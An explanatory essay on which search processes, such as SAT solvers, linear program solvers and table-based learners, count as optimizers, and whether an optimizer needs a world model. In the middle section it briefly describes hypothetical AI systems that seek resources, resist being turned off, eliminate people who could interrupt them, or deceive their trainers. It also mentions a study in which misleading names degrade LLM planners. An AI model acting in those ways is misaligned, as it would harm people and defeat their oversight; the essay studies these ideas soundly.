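# Which Search Processes Count as Optimizers, and Must an Optimizer Model Its Environment?

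## Two meanings of "optimizer"

In mathematics and computing, optimization means finding the best option among many, by some stated measure. Writers on AI safety also use the word for anything that reliably pushes the world towards particular outcomes, so "optimizer" has both meanings. A SAT solver and a thermostat show the difference. A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for true/false values that make the formula true, or shows that none exist. It may work through millions of combinations, but its only effect outside the computer is to give an answer. A thermostat changes the temperature of a room without searching, by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

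Part of the trouble is vocabulary. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, says on its wiki that the terminology around optimization "has not yet settled down". The word "agent" is also unsettled. The University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as a set of capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than adopting a canonical definition. But people who agreed on every definition could still disagree about whether a system that is very good at finding answers tends to become one that changes the world.

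### The basic terms

An optimization problem consists of a set of candidate answers and an objective, the criterion for ranking the candidates or determining which are acceptable. In symbols, given a set X and a function f that assigns each member of X a score, the task is to find an x in X that maximizes f(x).

Linear programs are a common kind of optimization problem, in which the objective is a weighted sum of the variables and each constraint limits such a sum. Suppose a bakery earns 3 on each batch of bread and 2 on each batch of cakes, and has oven time for four batches in total and flour for three batches of bread. With x batches of bread and y of cakes, the problem is to maximise 3x + 2y, where x + y is at most 4, x is at most 3 and neither is negative. The solution is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11.

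Search means generating candidates, or ruling them out, by testing them against an objective. Brute-force search tries every candidate, which for a formula with 30 variables can mean 2<sup>30</sup> assignments, or about a billion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition doesn't depend on how the system affects its surroundings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, so by this definition the optimizer was the person who designed the cap.

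For a system that acts, the environment is the part of the world outside the system, though people draw that boundary in different places for different purposes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, the environment usually includes everything the program cannot change at will, even the motors of a robot it controls. A policy is the rule that gives the system's action for each situation, and for each goal if the system accepts goals. It can be a short list or a long computation. A world model is information in the system from which one could predict how the environment will respond to actions, as a street map lets a driver predict where a left turn leads.

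"Agent" is the loosest of these words. In reinforcement learning it means whatever selects the actions. Philosophers often require more, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper on learned optimization, has used it for a system that searches over its own possible actions. That usage would exclude the thermostat and perhaps many animals.

An optimization problem supplies a function that can score any number of candidates. A SAT solver, for example, can try a million assignments and discard them all. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that a physical agent has no such function. It has to optimize an environment that contains it, using models small enough to fit inside that environment. A physical agent also can't always undo a failed attempt, as when a cook burns dinner.

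### Skalse's distinction

Joar Skalse's *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes an "optimizer_1", which solves a computational optimization problem, from an "optimizer_2", which optimizes its environment. Skalse's examples of the first are a computer running a linear program solver, a SAT solver, or gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections. People are optimizers in the second sense because they robustly act in ways that push their surroundings in a certain direction. A reinforcement learning agent is also an optimizer_2, but only within the environment it runs in. "Solver" and "steering system" are plainer names that don't suggest the second is an upgraded version of the first.

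Skalse, who also co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, did not claim to have discovered the distinction. Demski, whose *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimizers into two clusters, replied that he was drawing much the same distinction. Skalse's short post adds two cases meant to show that a system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other.

In the first, someone connects a linear program solver to a reinforcement learning environment. For example, the bakery program's two answers could set the wheel speeds of a robot in a maze, with the left wheel turning at speed 3 and the right wheel at speed 1. The robot would drive in circles until it hit a wall, wherever the exit was. A better solver would only find the same two numbers sooner, because they are already the best possible answer to the bakery problem, which has nothing to do with the maze.

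Skalse allowed for an exception: someone might do the "hooking up" in a particularly creative way. For the robot, that would mean writing the maze's layout into the constraints, so that the best answer is a route to the exit. How much this exception concedes is an open question. Rohin Shah, an early reader, took knowledge of the environment to be what separates the two kinds of optimizer.

### A learner that steers from a table

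Skalse's second case is a "tabular" reinforcement learner, a simple system that stores what it has learned in a table. Skalse asserts that such a system comes to push its environment in a consistent direction without running an optimization algorithm inside, but doesn't explain how.

Picture a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a reward of 1 for stepping right out of C, which ends the trip. The learner keeps one number for each pairing of a cell with an action, left or right, and all the numbers start at zero. Each is an estimate of the reward that will follow from that action in that cell. The learner usually takes the action with the higher number and now and then tries one at random. After every step it corrects a single entry:

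new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × highest value in the next cell − old value)

α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and each trip goes straight from A to the exit.

- On the first trip only the last step changes anything: "right in C" rises from 0 to 0.5.
- On the second, "right in B" rises to 0.225, because the cell after it now has some value, and "right in C" goes up to 0.75.
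- On the third, "right in A" leaves zero at last, at about 0.1.

With more trips, the entries for A, B and C approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If someone then puts the learner back in A, it heads for the exit again. The table also converges on the true values in any other environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

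This system never lays out and compares possible routes. It also has no explicit world model, because no entry records that a step right from B ends in C. Learners of this kind can still appear to plan ahead. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one can learn to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent without searching through sequences of future moves.

Picking the higher of two numbers seems to be a search, if a tiny one, but this matters little because the comparison is unnecessary after training. One can then replace the numbers with a list of one action for each cell, which steers just as well without comparing anything. The trial and error that produced the list has a better claim to be a search, and it took place over many trips through the corridor and finished before the list existed.

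Michie (1963) described a machine that illustrates the same point. Donald Michie had no computer available, so he built MENACE, which plays noughts and crosses, from about 304 matchboxes and a supply of beads. Each box stands for one layout of the board and holds beads for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current layout and draws a bead at random to choose the move. According to the University of Göttingen's *MENACE* page, all moves are equally likely at first, and rewards then change the bead counts so that promising moves come up more often. The machine's play improves even though drawing a bead involves no comparison of moves. Michie noted that the method works only if the choice-points are few enough to list one by one. A chess player or a robot in a city faces too many. It is much less clear than the corridor example suggests that a system could steer through a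 world of that size on stored responses alone.

### Why it matters which kind a system is

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that gather resources and resist shutdown. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek them. This is called instrumental convergence. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of these arguments, says that the case for expecting power-seeking from agentic AI relies on instrumental convergence, which may hold only weakly or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. Even if it holds strongly, the argument is about steering systems, because resources are useful to a system whose outputs depend on what those outputs will bring about. It is hard to see how resources would help a program that stops after printing "3 and 1".

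Skalse illustrated the contrast with two computers, one that solves very large linear programs very quickly and another that solves linear programs but also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Only the second behaves as the safety arguments describe, though the first may well be the better solver.

Skalse objected that some of those arguments move from one kind of system to the other without justification. The main example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that plans its own search for a solution. Bostrom suggests that such software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse accepted that the software would be a powerful solver but saw no argument that it would therefore start to steer. Skalse did not claim that this could never happen, and several readers thought it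 more likely than the post implied. Some reasoned that training can reshape a solver from outside, and others that every solver is also a physical machine.

Much practical planning depends on who is right. Eric Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services" holds that advanced AI need not be agentic or power-seeking by default, although *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adds that there may be pressures in that direction. If strong solvers stay solvers, people could build them, ask them hard questions and act on the answers themselves. That plan fails if solvers stop being just solvers when they become strong enough to be useful.

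Solvers are not necessarily harmless. In a reply to Skalse, Hubinger noted that every search procedure has an objective, which can be the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. The agent may learn to reach red things instead, which would show up in a maze with blue doors and red objects. Hubinger thought this kind of failure requires only a search with the wrong objective, but that a system that deceives its trainers probably has to be a steering system.

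### Four parts of a system

The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists more than a dozen proposed tests for telling these systems apart. They include whether the system goes through a list of potential answers, whether it has an explicit model of the world, whether it hits a small target in a large space of possibilities, and how well it keeps working when its environment changes. Most of the tests concern the search, the world model, the path from an answer to an action, or the effect on the environment.

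| System | Search | World model | Path from answer to action | Effect on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Yes | None, unless the formula describes part of the world | A person reads the answer | None in any consistent direction |
| Bakery program wired to a robot | Yes | None of the maze | Wires to the wheels | Motion, but not towards anything |
| Table-based learner, after training | None, or a comparison of a few numbers | No explicit one | The table gives the action | Reaches the reward from any cell |
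| Thermostat | None | No explicit one | A switch | Keeps the room near a set temperature |
| Person planning a walk home | Yes | Yes | The person walks the route | Gets home, even if a road is closed |

Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on the search column and also requires the system to represent its objective. Skalse's second sense depends on the last column. Most of the hard cases come from the two columns in between. If someone gives a SAT solver a formula that describes a room and its heating, and connects its answer to the radiator, every column has an entry. People can agree on all of those entries and still disagree about whether to credit the steering to the solver or to whoever wrote the formula and connected the radiator.

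## What a solver does inside, and whether that is optimization

Most modern SAT solvers expect their formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", and the formula is true when every clause in the list is true. This one has three variables and four clauses:

(x1 or x2), (not x1 or x3), (not x1 or x2), (not x2 or not x3)

The variables could stand for software packages, with x1 meaning "install package 1". The user needs package 1 or package 2, package 1 requires packages 2 and 3, and packages 2 and 3 conflict. An assignment gives every variable a value, and a satisfying assignment makes the formula true.

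### One formula, two methods

Brute force tries the assignments in order, with 0 for false and 1 for true. It rejects 000 and 001 because the first clause requires x1 or x2 to be true. The third assignment, 010, makes all four clauses true, so the program stops there and the user installs package 2 alone.

If no assignment had worked, the program would have tried all eight. A formula with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion assignments a second would need more than 36 years for 60 variables and about 40 trillion years for 100.

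Most solvers in practical use rely instead on conflict-driven clause learning, which Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, set out as a loop. On the package formula it could run like this:

1. The solver makes a decision, which means that it picks a variable and guesses a value. Suppose it guesses that x1 is true.
2. Next comes propagation, in which the solver works out what the guess forces. When every condition in a clause but one is false, the remaining one has to be true. With x1 true, the second clause forces x3 to be true and the third forces x2 to be true.
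3. This produces a conflict, because the fourth clause needs x2 or x3 to be false.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to its cause. It starts from the broken clause, "not x2 or not x3". The second clause forced x3, so the solver combines the two, cancelling "x3" against "not x3", and gets "not x1 or not x2". Combining that with the third clause cancels x2 and leaves "not x1". The solver adds this to the formula as a learned clause.

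The solver then drops its guess and propagates again. Now x1 has to be false, so the first clause forces x2 to be true and the fourth forces x3 to be false. The answer is 010 again, after one wrong guess.

A learned clause follows logically from the existing clauses, so adding it can't remove a solution. The clause "not x1" rules out all four assignments in which x1 is true, though the solver had reached only one of them. Learned clauses in large formulas are usually longer and rule out a smaller share of assignments, since a clause with k conditions excludes one in every 2<sup>k</sup>.

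Suppose the user also requires package 1 or package 3, which adds the clause "x1 or x3". The run is the same until x1 and x3 both have to be false, which breaks the new clause. The solver has no guess left to undo, so it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. It can also write out its reasoning as a proof for another program to check. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), an overview of the field, mentions a proof of more than 200 terabytes for a problem about whole numbers with a² + b² = c².

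Clause learning works very well on formulas that come from real problems. *Propositional SAT Solving* (Marques-Silva and Malik, 2018) reports that solvers can often handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands or even millions of variables. But nobody has published a method that is fast on every formula. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking it takes seconds. The question was still open in late November 2026, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

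Even so, the worst formulas may take far fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that formulas with three conditions per clause take exponential time in the worst case.

### Searching for something that scores high

Whether any of this is optimization depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search for elements that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through a network's possible settings for ones that do well. An image classifier trained this way generally doesn't qualify, however accurate it is.

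They set behaviour aside because every system optimizes something if judged by behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger gave a more practical reason in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Two trained models can act alike throughout training, one by searching for ways to meet an objective and the other by following a collection of rules of thumb, and then act very differently in a new situation. Predicting which of them training will produce therefore requires comparing what they are like inside, for example which is simpler.

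The definition is motivated by a worry about systems that consistently push in an unsafe direction. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough reason to expect this behavior, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

Linear program solvers fit the definition well. In the bakery problem, the possible combinations of bread and cakes form a four-sided region, and the best combination is at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves from corner to corner as long as the score improves. It can start with no baking, which earns 0, move to three batches of bread, which earn 9, and then add a batch of cakes to reach 11. Moving along either edge from there would lower the score, so it stops. It never visits the fourth corner, four batches of cakes, which would earn 8.

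A SAT solver is harder to classify as an optimizer, because an assignment either satisfies the formula or doesn't. One reader of *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* thought of optimizing as making a number go up or down and couldn't see what that number would be for a SAT solver. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers are built as optimizers, for example by looking for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. This is true of some solvers, but the clause-learning run above never counted satisfied clauses.

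We can turn satisfiability into a maximization problem by scoring each assignment 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Any satisfying assignment is then a maximum. But if no assignment satisfies the formula, as with the five-clause version of the package formula, they all score 0 and are all maxima. A program that only maximized the score could return any of them, while a SAT solver returns no assignment. A MaxSAT solver tries to satisfy as many clauses as it can, so it can rank assignments by the number of clauses they satisfy. The best possible result here is four clauses out of five, which six of the eight assignments achieve.

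Still, counting the MaxSAT solver as an optimizer but not the SAT solver would be odd, because a SAT solver is most of what one needs to build a MaxSAT solver. One can use it to check whether any assignment satisfies all five clauses and, if none does, whether any satisfies four. "Scores high" therefore makes more sense if it includes meeting a pass mark.

The difference between satisfying and maximizing matters more for what a system goes on to do. If the bakery will accept any plan that earns at least 9, the program can stop at three batches of bread, while a maximizer has to continue to 11. Hubinger and colleagues worry that an optimizer may take extreme actions to raise its score. Setting a minimum score removes that incentive only if ordinary answers reach it, and only one assignment in eight satisfies the four-clause formula.

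A program that guesses assignments at random until one satisfies the formula seems to meet the definition of an optimizer, because it generates candidates and tests them against an explicit criterion. It needs eight guesses on average for the four-clause formula and runs forever on the five-clause version, but the definition sets no standard of efficiency. Another reader of Skalse's post suggested that such a program might not be an optimizer unless it kept a record of the best assignment so far. If the program printed its first guess without testing it, it would no longer be searching.

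By contrast, some programs find the best answer without looking at any candidates. The expression x² − 6x + 11 has its lowest value where x is 3. A program can get this from the general rule that ax² + bx + c, with a positive, is lowest at −b/2a. It divides 6 by 2 and is finished, having never calculated the value of the expression anywhere. By the definition this program isn't an optimizer, while the random guesser is. (One-step solvers are also awkward for definitions that look for gradual convergence on a target.)

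### Where search shades into calculation

For some formulas, either approach is possible. One example requires every two of three variables to differ, which is impossible because there are only two values. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, and count 1 + 1 as 0, the requirements are x1 + x2 = 1, x2 + x3 = 1 and x1 + x3 = 1. Adding the first two equations cancels x2 and gives x1 + x3 = 0, which contradicts the third.

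This is Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, point out that it solves constraints of this type in polynomial time, whereas clause learning can need exponentially long proofs. But elimination can't handle other types of constraint.

In elimination, each new equation rules out half of the remaining assignments, much as "not x1" ruled out half of the eight, even though the process doesn't look like a search. If ruling out assignments by deduction counts as search, the definition covers almost any algorithm that solves a problem. A narrower reading would require the program to try something that may turn out to be wrong, as the clause-learning solver did with x1. Whether a program is searching could then depend on the formula it is given. If the package formula had included "not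 x1" from the start, the same solver would have solved it by propagation, without a guess, and would only have been calculating.

An "explicitly represented" objective has to be whatever the selection in fact depends on, even if the names in the code suggest otherwise. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program with a variable named "my_utility" that stands for the length of the path, and a function named "my_maximizer" that, through bad programming, minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its real objective is the reverse of what the names suggest. In a SAT solver, the objective is easy to locate because it is the list of clauses.

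### General search and cheap redirection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines a general search process as one that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Checking every possibility is a very inefficient way to do this. Better methods reuse the answers to subproblems, or solve a simplified problem first and use the result to guide work on the real one. Wentworth argues that people working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on methods like these, and little on examining particular solutions.

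One critic argued from the same observation that human reasoning is not very search-like, since gradient descent may go through millions of candidates while a person considers perhaps a few dozen. The critic also found it strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search, although it seems to meet Wentworth's description. Much of this disagreement is about the word "search", which Wentworth uses as a near-synonym for "optimization" and the critic uses for one kind of optimization.

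Another objection was that the description includes lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Counting the possible formulas supports this reply. Three variables allow 26 different clauses, excluding those that are always true, and so about 67 million formulas. A table with an answer for each would fit on a laptop. Four variables allow 80 clauses and more than a trillion trillion formulas. Nobody could store a table that large, but a SAT solver of a few thousand lines accepts all of these formulas.

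Green and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a new, specialized SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas. Many of these solvers identify the kind of problem a formula came from and then use a method suited to it. One recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because they require more rooks than the rows can hold. This solver isn't a general search process by Wentworth's standard, and a counting argument is hardly a search at all. The team also built a general-purpose solver from over a hundred of these specialized ones, and it won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. It handles a broad class of problems even though many of its parts don't, so passing Wentworth's test reveals little about what happens inside a solver.

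A 2021 proposal instead defines an optimizer by how easily it could be made to serve a different objective. A system qualifies if, for a wide range of other objectives, some change would make it score unusually well on that objective. Describing the change must take much less than describing such a high-scoring system from scratch. A toaster fails, because the parts that make it good at toasting are little help with anything else. The bakery program passes easily. If cakes come to earn 3 and bread 2, changing two numbers is enough to make it recommend four batches of cakes, for a total of 12.

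The three tests often agree, but the exceptions are instructive:

| Procedure | Searches for an explicit objective | Takes a broad class of problems | Cheap to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause-learning SAT solver | Yes, if a pass mark counts | Yes | Yes, by changing the formula |
| MaxSAT solver | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the clauses |
| Linear program solver | Yes | Fairly broad | Yes, by changing the weights or limits |
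| Random guessing with a check | Yes | Yes, but hopeless on large problems | Yes, by changing the check |
| The −b/2a rule | No | No | Only to similar expressions |
| Rook-placement specialist | No, it counts | No | No |

An early objection to the redirection test was that a chess program consisting largely of chess-specific rules and stored openings is hard to convert to checkers or Go, but it seems wrong to say that it doesn't optimize. The reply was that conversion needn't be easy. If the program contains a planning algorithm, someone building a checkers program could get a head start by keeping that part and replacing the rest.

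The comparison with starting from scratch causes more trouble. The shortest description of a system that solves the package formula is "print 010". This is shorter than the formula itself, so redirecting a SAT solver to the formula takes a longer description than starting from scratch. The test works better for systems that must do well in many different situations, where no short list of answers is enough.

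The choice of test depends on the worry. A system that selects by a bad criterion can do harm even if it handles only one kind of problem, and the definition from Hubinger and colleagues is the natural one for that worry. Generality and redirection matter more for whether an ability developed for one purpose would carry over to another. Wentworth thinks this is what matters in arguments about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run a search to meet an objective, though finding such a search inside a trained network is a separate problem.

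### Three things called a model

A solver can also have a "model" in more than one sense. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that satisfies it. The four-clause formula has one model, 010, and the five-clause version has none. "Model counting" means counting satisfying assignments, and *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes model-counting programs as essential tools for reasoning about probabilities. A model of this kind is an answer, and it needn't contain information about how the solver found it.

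A program's model can also mean what it has learned about the problem it is working on. The clause "not x1" is a small example, since it records that setting x1 to true cannot lead to a solution. Marques-Silva and colleagues say that the rules for choosing the next variable must receive feedback from the search, and many solvers favour variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Solvers also estimate which learned clauses will be useful later and delete others to save memory. All of this information helps predict how the rest of the search will go.

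The solver in the package example has no world model, because nothing in it predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Its variables could equally stand for dinner guests. Suppose the host wants guest 1 or guest 2, guest 1 will come only if both of the others do, and guests 2 and 3 refuse to sit at the same table. The formula, guess, conflict, learned clause and answer would all be the same. Someone who inspected the solver's entire memory couldn't tell whether x1 was a package or a person, let alone what would happen if the package were installed or the person invited.

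The rook specialist comes closer, because its code includes facts about rooks and rows. But those facts only support conclusions about which formulas have solutions, not predictions about what would happen on a real chessboard if someone moved a piece.

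## A solver that is given a description of the world

A SAT solver working on packages or dinner guests does not predict how the world will respond to an action. In the September 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah suggested that typical solvers differ from Skalse's second kind of optimizer because they lack this knowledge about the environment. Shah then imagined someone writing the dynamics of the world as a formula and asking a very powerful SAT solver for actions that accomplish some goal. Shah thought this would look like the second kind of optimizer.

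Skalse had allowed for such a case, saying that someone might connect a solver to an environment in a particularly creative way. But if Shah is right, changing only the input can turn the same program from a mere solver into a steering system.

### Planning as satisfiability

An encoding translates a situation in the world into a formal problem that a solver accepts. Encodings like the one Shah imagined have existed on a small scale since 1992, when the computer scientists Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed them in *Planning as satisfiability*. Each variable stands either for a fact at one moment, such as "block A is on block B at time 3", or for an action that begins at that moment. The clauses describe the starting situation, the goal and the effects of the actions. A satisfying assignment gives a plan and a record of everything that happens as someone carries it out.

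Kautz and Selman (1996) restate four conditions that guarantee that every satisfying assignment is a valid plan. The conditions are that an action implies its preconditions and effects, exactly one action happens at each moment, the formula describes the starting situation completely, and whatever an action doesn't change stays as it was. *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) gives the theorem that, for a standard version of the encoding, the formula for t steps is satisfiable if and only if some sequence of t actions reaches the goal. Since each formula covers a fixed number of steps, the simplest planners try 0 steps, then 1, then 2, and so on until they find a formula with a solution.

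### Two rooms and a door

Suppose a robot in room A has to be in room B after two steps, and the door between the rooms starts closed. At each step the robot can open the door, move through it into room B, or wait. Ten variables are enough to describe this:

- D0, D1 and D2 mean that the door is open at the start, after the first step and after the second.
- B0, B1 and B2 mean that the robot is in room B at those times.
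- O1 and O2 mean that the robot opens the door in the first or second step.
- M1 and M2 mean that it moves in the first or second step.

Waiting needs no variable, because the robot waits whenever it neither opens nor moves. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments.

Three of the clauses have a single condition each. "Not D0" and "not B0" describe the start, and "B2" is the goal. The other sixteen describe how the two rooms work:

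| Fact about the rooms | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door leaves it open | not O1 or D1 | not O2 or D2 |
| Moving requires an open door | not M1 or D0 | not M2 or D1 |
| Moving takes the robot to room B | not M1 or B1 | not M2 or B2 |
| The robot does at most one thing per step | not O1 or not M1 | not O2 or not M2 |
| A closed door stays closed unless the robot opens it | D0 or not D1 or O1 | D1 or not D2 or O2 |
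| A robot in room A stays there unless it moves | B0 or not B1 or M1 | B1 or not B2 or M2 |
| An open door stays open | not D0 or D1 | not D1 or D2 |
| A robot in room B stays there | not B0 or B1 | not B1 or B2 |

The solution follows in five steps:

1. The door starts closed, so the robot can't move in the first step, and M1 is false.
2. The robot starts in room A and doesn't move, so it is still there after the first step, and B1 is false.
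3. It has to be in room B at the end, so it moves in the second step, and M2 is true.
4. That move requires the door to be open by then, so D1 is true. It also rules out opening the door in the same step, so O2 is false.
5. The door was closed at the start and open after the first step, so the robot opened it, and O1 is true. The door then stays open, so D2 is true.

This fixes all ten variables, so the only solution is to open the door and then move. A clause-learning solver finds this solution by propagation, without guessing. If "search" means trying something that may turn out to be wrong, the solver plans the robot's route without searching.

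The deduction runs forward from the closed door and then backward from the goal. Kautz and Selman considered the ability to work in both directions a strength. Their solvers had no explicit indication of which variables stood for goals or actions, so, unlike most planning systems, they were not confined to planning in one direction.

The formula for one step has no solution, because the robot can't get through a closed door. With three steps there are six solutions, one for each three-step plan that works, including plans with a pointless step, such as opening the door twice before moving. For planning problems in general, *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes the same one-to-one match between satisfying assignments and plans.

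The formula needs the rows about things staying as they are, even though they look too obvious to write down. In *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, Kautz, McAllester and Selman discuss a family of such clauses, which allow a fact to change only if an action that could have changed it took place. Without the row that keeps the robot in room A unless it moves, the two-room formula has ten solutions instead of one. In two of them, the robot waits twice but still ends up in room B. Kautz and Selman call such assignments "unintended" models. A solver can return one as readily as a valid plan, because both satisfy the formula.

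### How much of the world fits in a formula

In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* (2006), Kautz recalls that the idea began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and didn't look like a practical way to plan. By 1996 it was competitive. One of Kautz and Selman's solvers found a shortest possible plan for rearranging 19 blocks, with 36 steps, in about 16 minutes. A planner of this kind did very badly at the International Planning Competition in 2000, but in 2004 another, Satplan, won the track for optimal plans by a wide margin.

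The method is still in use. *Dsat* (2026) presents a solver for variables with more than two values and tests it on 190 formulas from block-stacking problems. For each problem, one formula allows just enough steps for a plan and four allow too few. An ordinary SAT solver needs a separate true/false variable for every value, so a robot that could be in any of ten rooms needs ten position variables for each moment. Formulas therefore grow quickly, and much of the research is about keeping them small. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) introduces encodings whose size grows in proportion to the plan's length, replacing one that grows with the square of the length. The new encodings did better than the previous best in five of nine benchmark domains.

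Classical planning, as in the two-room example, simplifies the world's dynamics by assuming a single known starting situation and actions whose effects are certain. Suppose instead that the door may jam once. With three steps, the robot can still be sure of success by trying the door twice and then moving, but the planner has to find a plan that works whether or not the door jams. Rintanen writes this as a formula with an extra layer: there is a plan such that, for every combination of chance events, the goal is reached. Such formulas are generally harder to solve than ordinary SAT problems. If the door can jam every time, no fixed list of actions, however long, is certain to work. A robot that can see the door could use a branching plan, with different actions for different observations.

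Shah wrote that someone would "somehow" encode the world, and most of the difficulty is in doing that. But the conceptual question doesn't depend on scale, since it arises even for a formula about two rooms.

### Where the world model is

The two-room formula contains a world model, because one can use it to predict the results of the robot's actions by replacing the goal clause with clauses that fix the actions. If the robot opens the door and then moves, propagation shows that it ends up in room B. If it waits twice, it ends up in room A. If it tries to move first, the clauses contradict one another, because the door is closed.

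The solver's code contains no model of the world, since it is the same whatever the input describes. Engineers can also replace the solver without changing the description of the world. According to Kautz, the 2004 version of Satplan had no new kinds of encoding and owed its comeback to better SAT solvers and harder competition problems. One formula about airport traffic had about 250,000 variables and almost 14 million clauses. A solver from 2001 took 847 seconds to solve it and one from 2004 took 13 seconds, though neither contained any information about airports.

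Solvers adapted for planning are a partial exception. In a web overview also called *Planning as Satisfiability*, Rintanen reports that nearly all work in this area has used general-purpose solvers, but that a very simple rule for choosing the next variable, designed for planning, makes them much more competitive. The rule makes the solver work backward from the goal. A solver with this rule contains some information about plans in general, but that information would not help predict what a particular door will do.

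Changing the names in a problem can show whether a planner uses information from outside the formal description. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave 360 planning tasks to language models and to classical planners, which use only that description. They then replaced every name for an action, object or relation with a random string.

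| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

Renaming makes no difference to the classical planner. The language models evidently get some help from words such as "drive" and "truck", whose meanings they learned in training, so part of the information they use to plan is in the model and not in the task. The drop in performance is only a rough measure of that part, because random strings may also be harder for a language model to keep track of, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone. Deliberately misleading names lower performance more. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), Obadinma and Zhu trained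 a language model to invent such names, which could lower other models' planning performance by more than 70%. The renamed tasks were still solvable, and a symbolic solver would have found the plans.

The formula is a model of the door only because of something outside it, such as a note that explains the variables or a wire from O1 to a motor on the door. The same nineteen clauses also describe a phone. Let D mean that the phone is unlocked, B that a message has been sent, O that the user unlocks the phone and M that the user sends the message. The phone starts locked, sending requires an unlocked phone, and a sent message stays sent. The only solution is now to unlock the phone and then send the message.

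The program that writes the formula may supply that link, but it needn't contain any information about doors. A general encoder takes a list of objects and actions, usually written by a person, and turns it into clauses by fixed rules. Sometimes a language model writes the formal description instead. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes SATLM, in which a language model turns a problem in ordinary language into formal constraints, which a SAT solver then solves. In one set-up in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), a language model writes formulas for the dynamics of the environment, the starting situation and the goal. The information about the world in such a system comes partly from the user's description and partly from the language model, and the solver receives it as clauses.

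The most defensible answer is that the world model belongs to the combination of formula, solver and interpretation, for as long as the run lasts. A planner that includes an encoder and a stored description of the rooms has a world model even between runs. The solver alone never has its own. It uses the one encoded in its current formula, and the next formula may be about packages instead of rooms.

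This complicates Shah's proposal. The same SAT solver can meet the criterion "has knowledge about the environment" with one input and fail it with another, so the criterion can only classify a solver together with its input. It still explains the difference between the two-room planner and the bakery program wired to a robot. Both programs can be excellent at search and both can drive wheels, but only the planner's input contains enough information to work out how its answer will affect the robot's position.

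### Knowing, acting and caring

One reader of the newsletter objected that a SAT solver can be arbitrarily good at solving SAT problems, including ones that encode the dynamics of our world, without acting to change its environment. The reader's example was a brute-force search with arbitrarily large computing power. In the two-room case, such a program would print "open, move" and stop. If the clauses described the whole planet, it would run for much longer and then print the first plan that worked, but nobody would have to carry out the plan.

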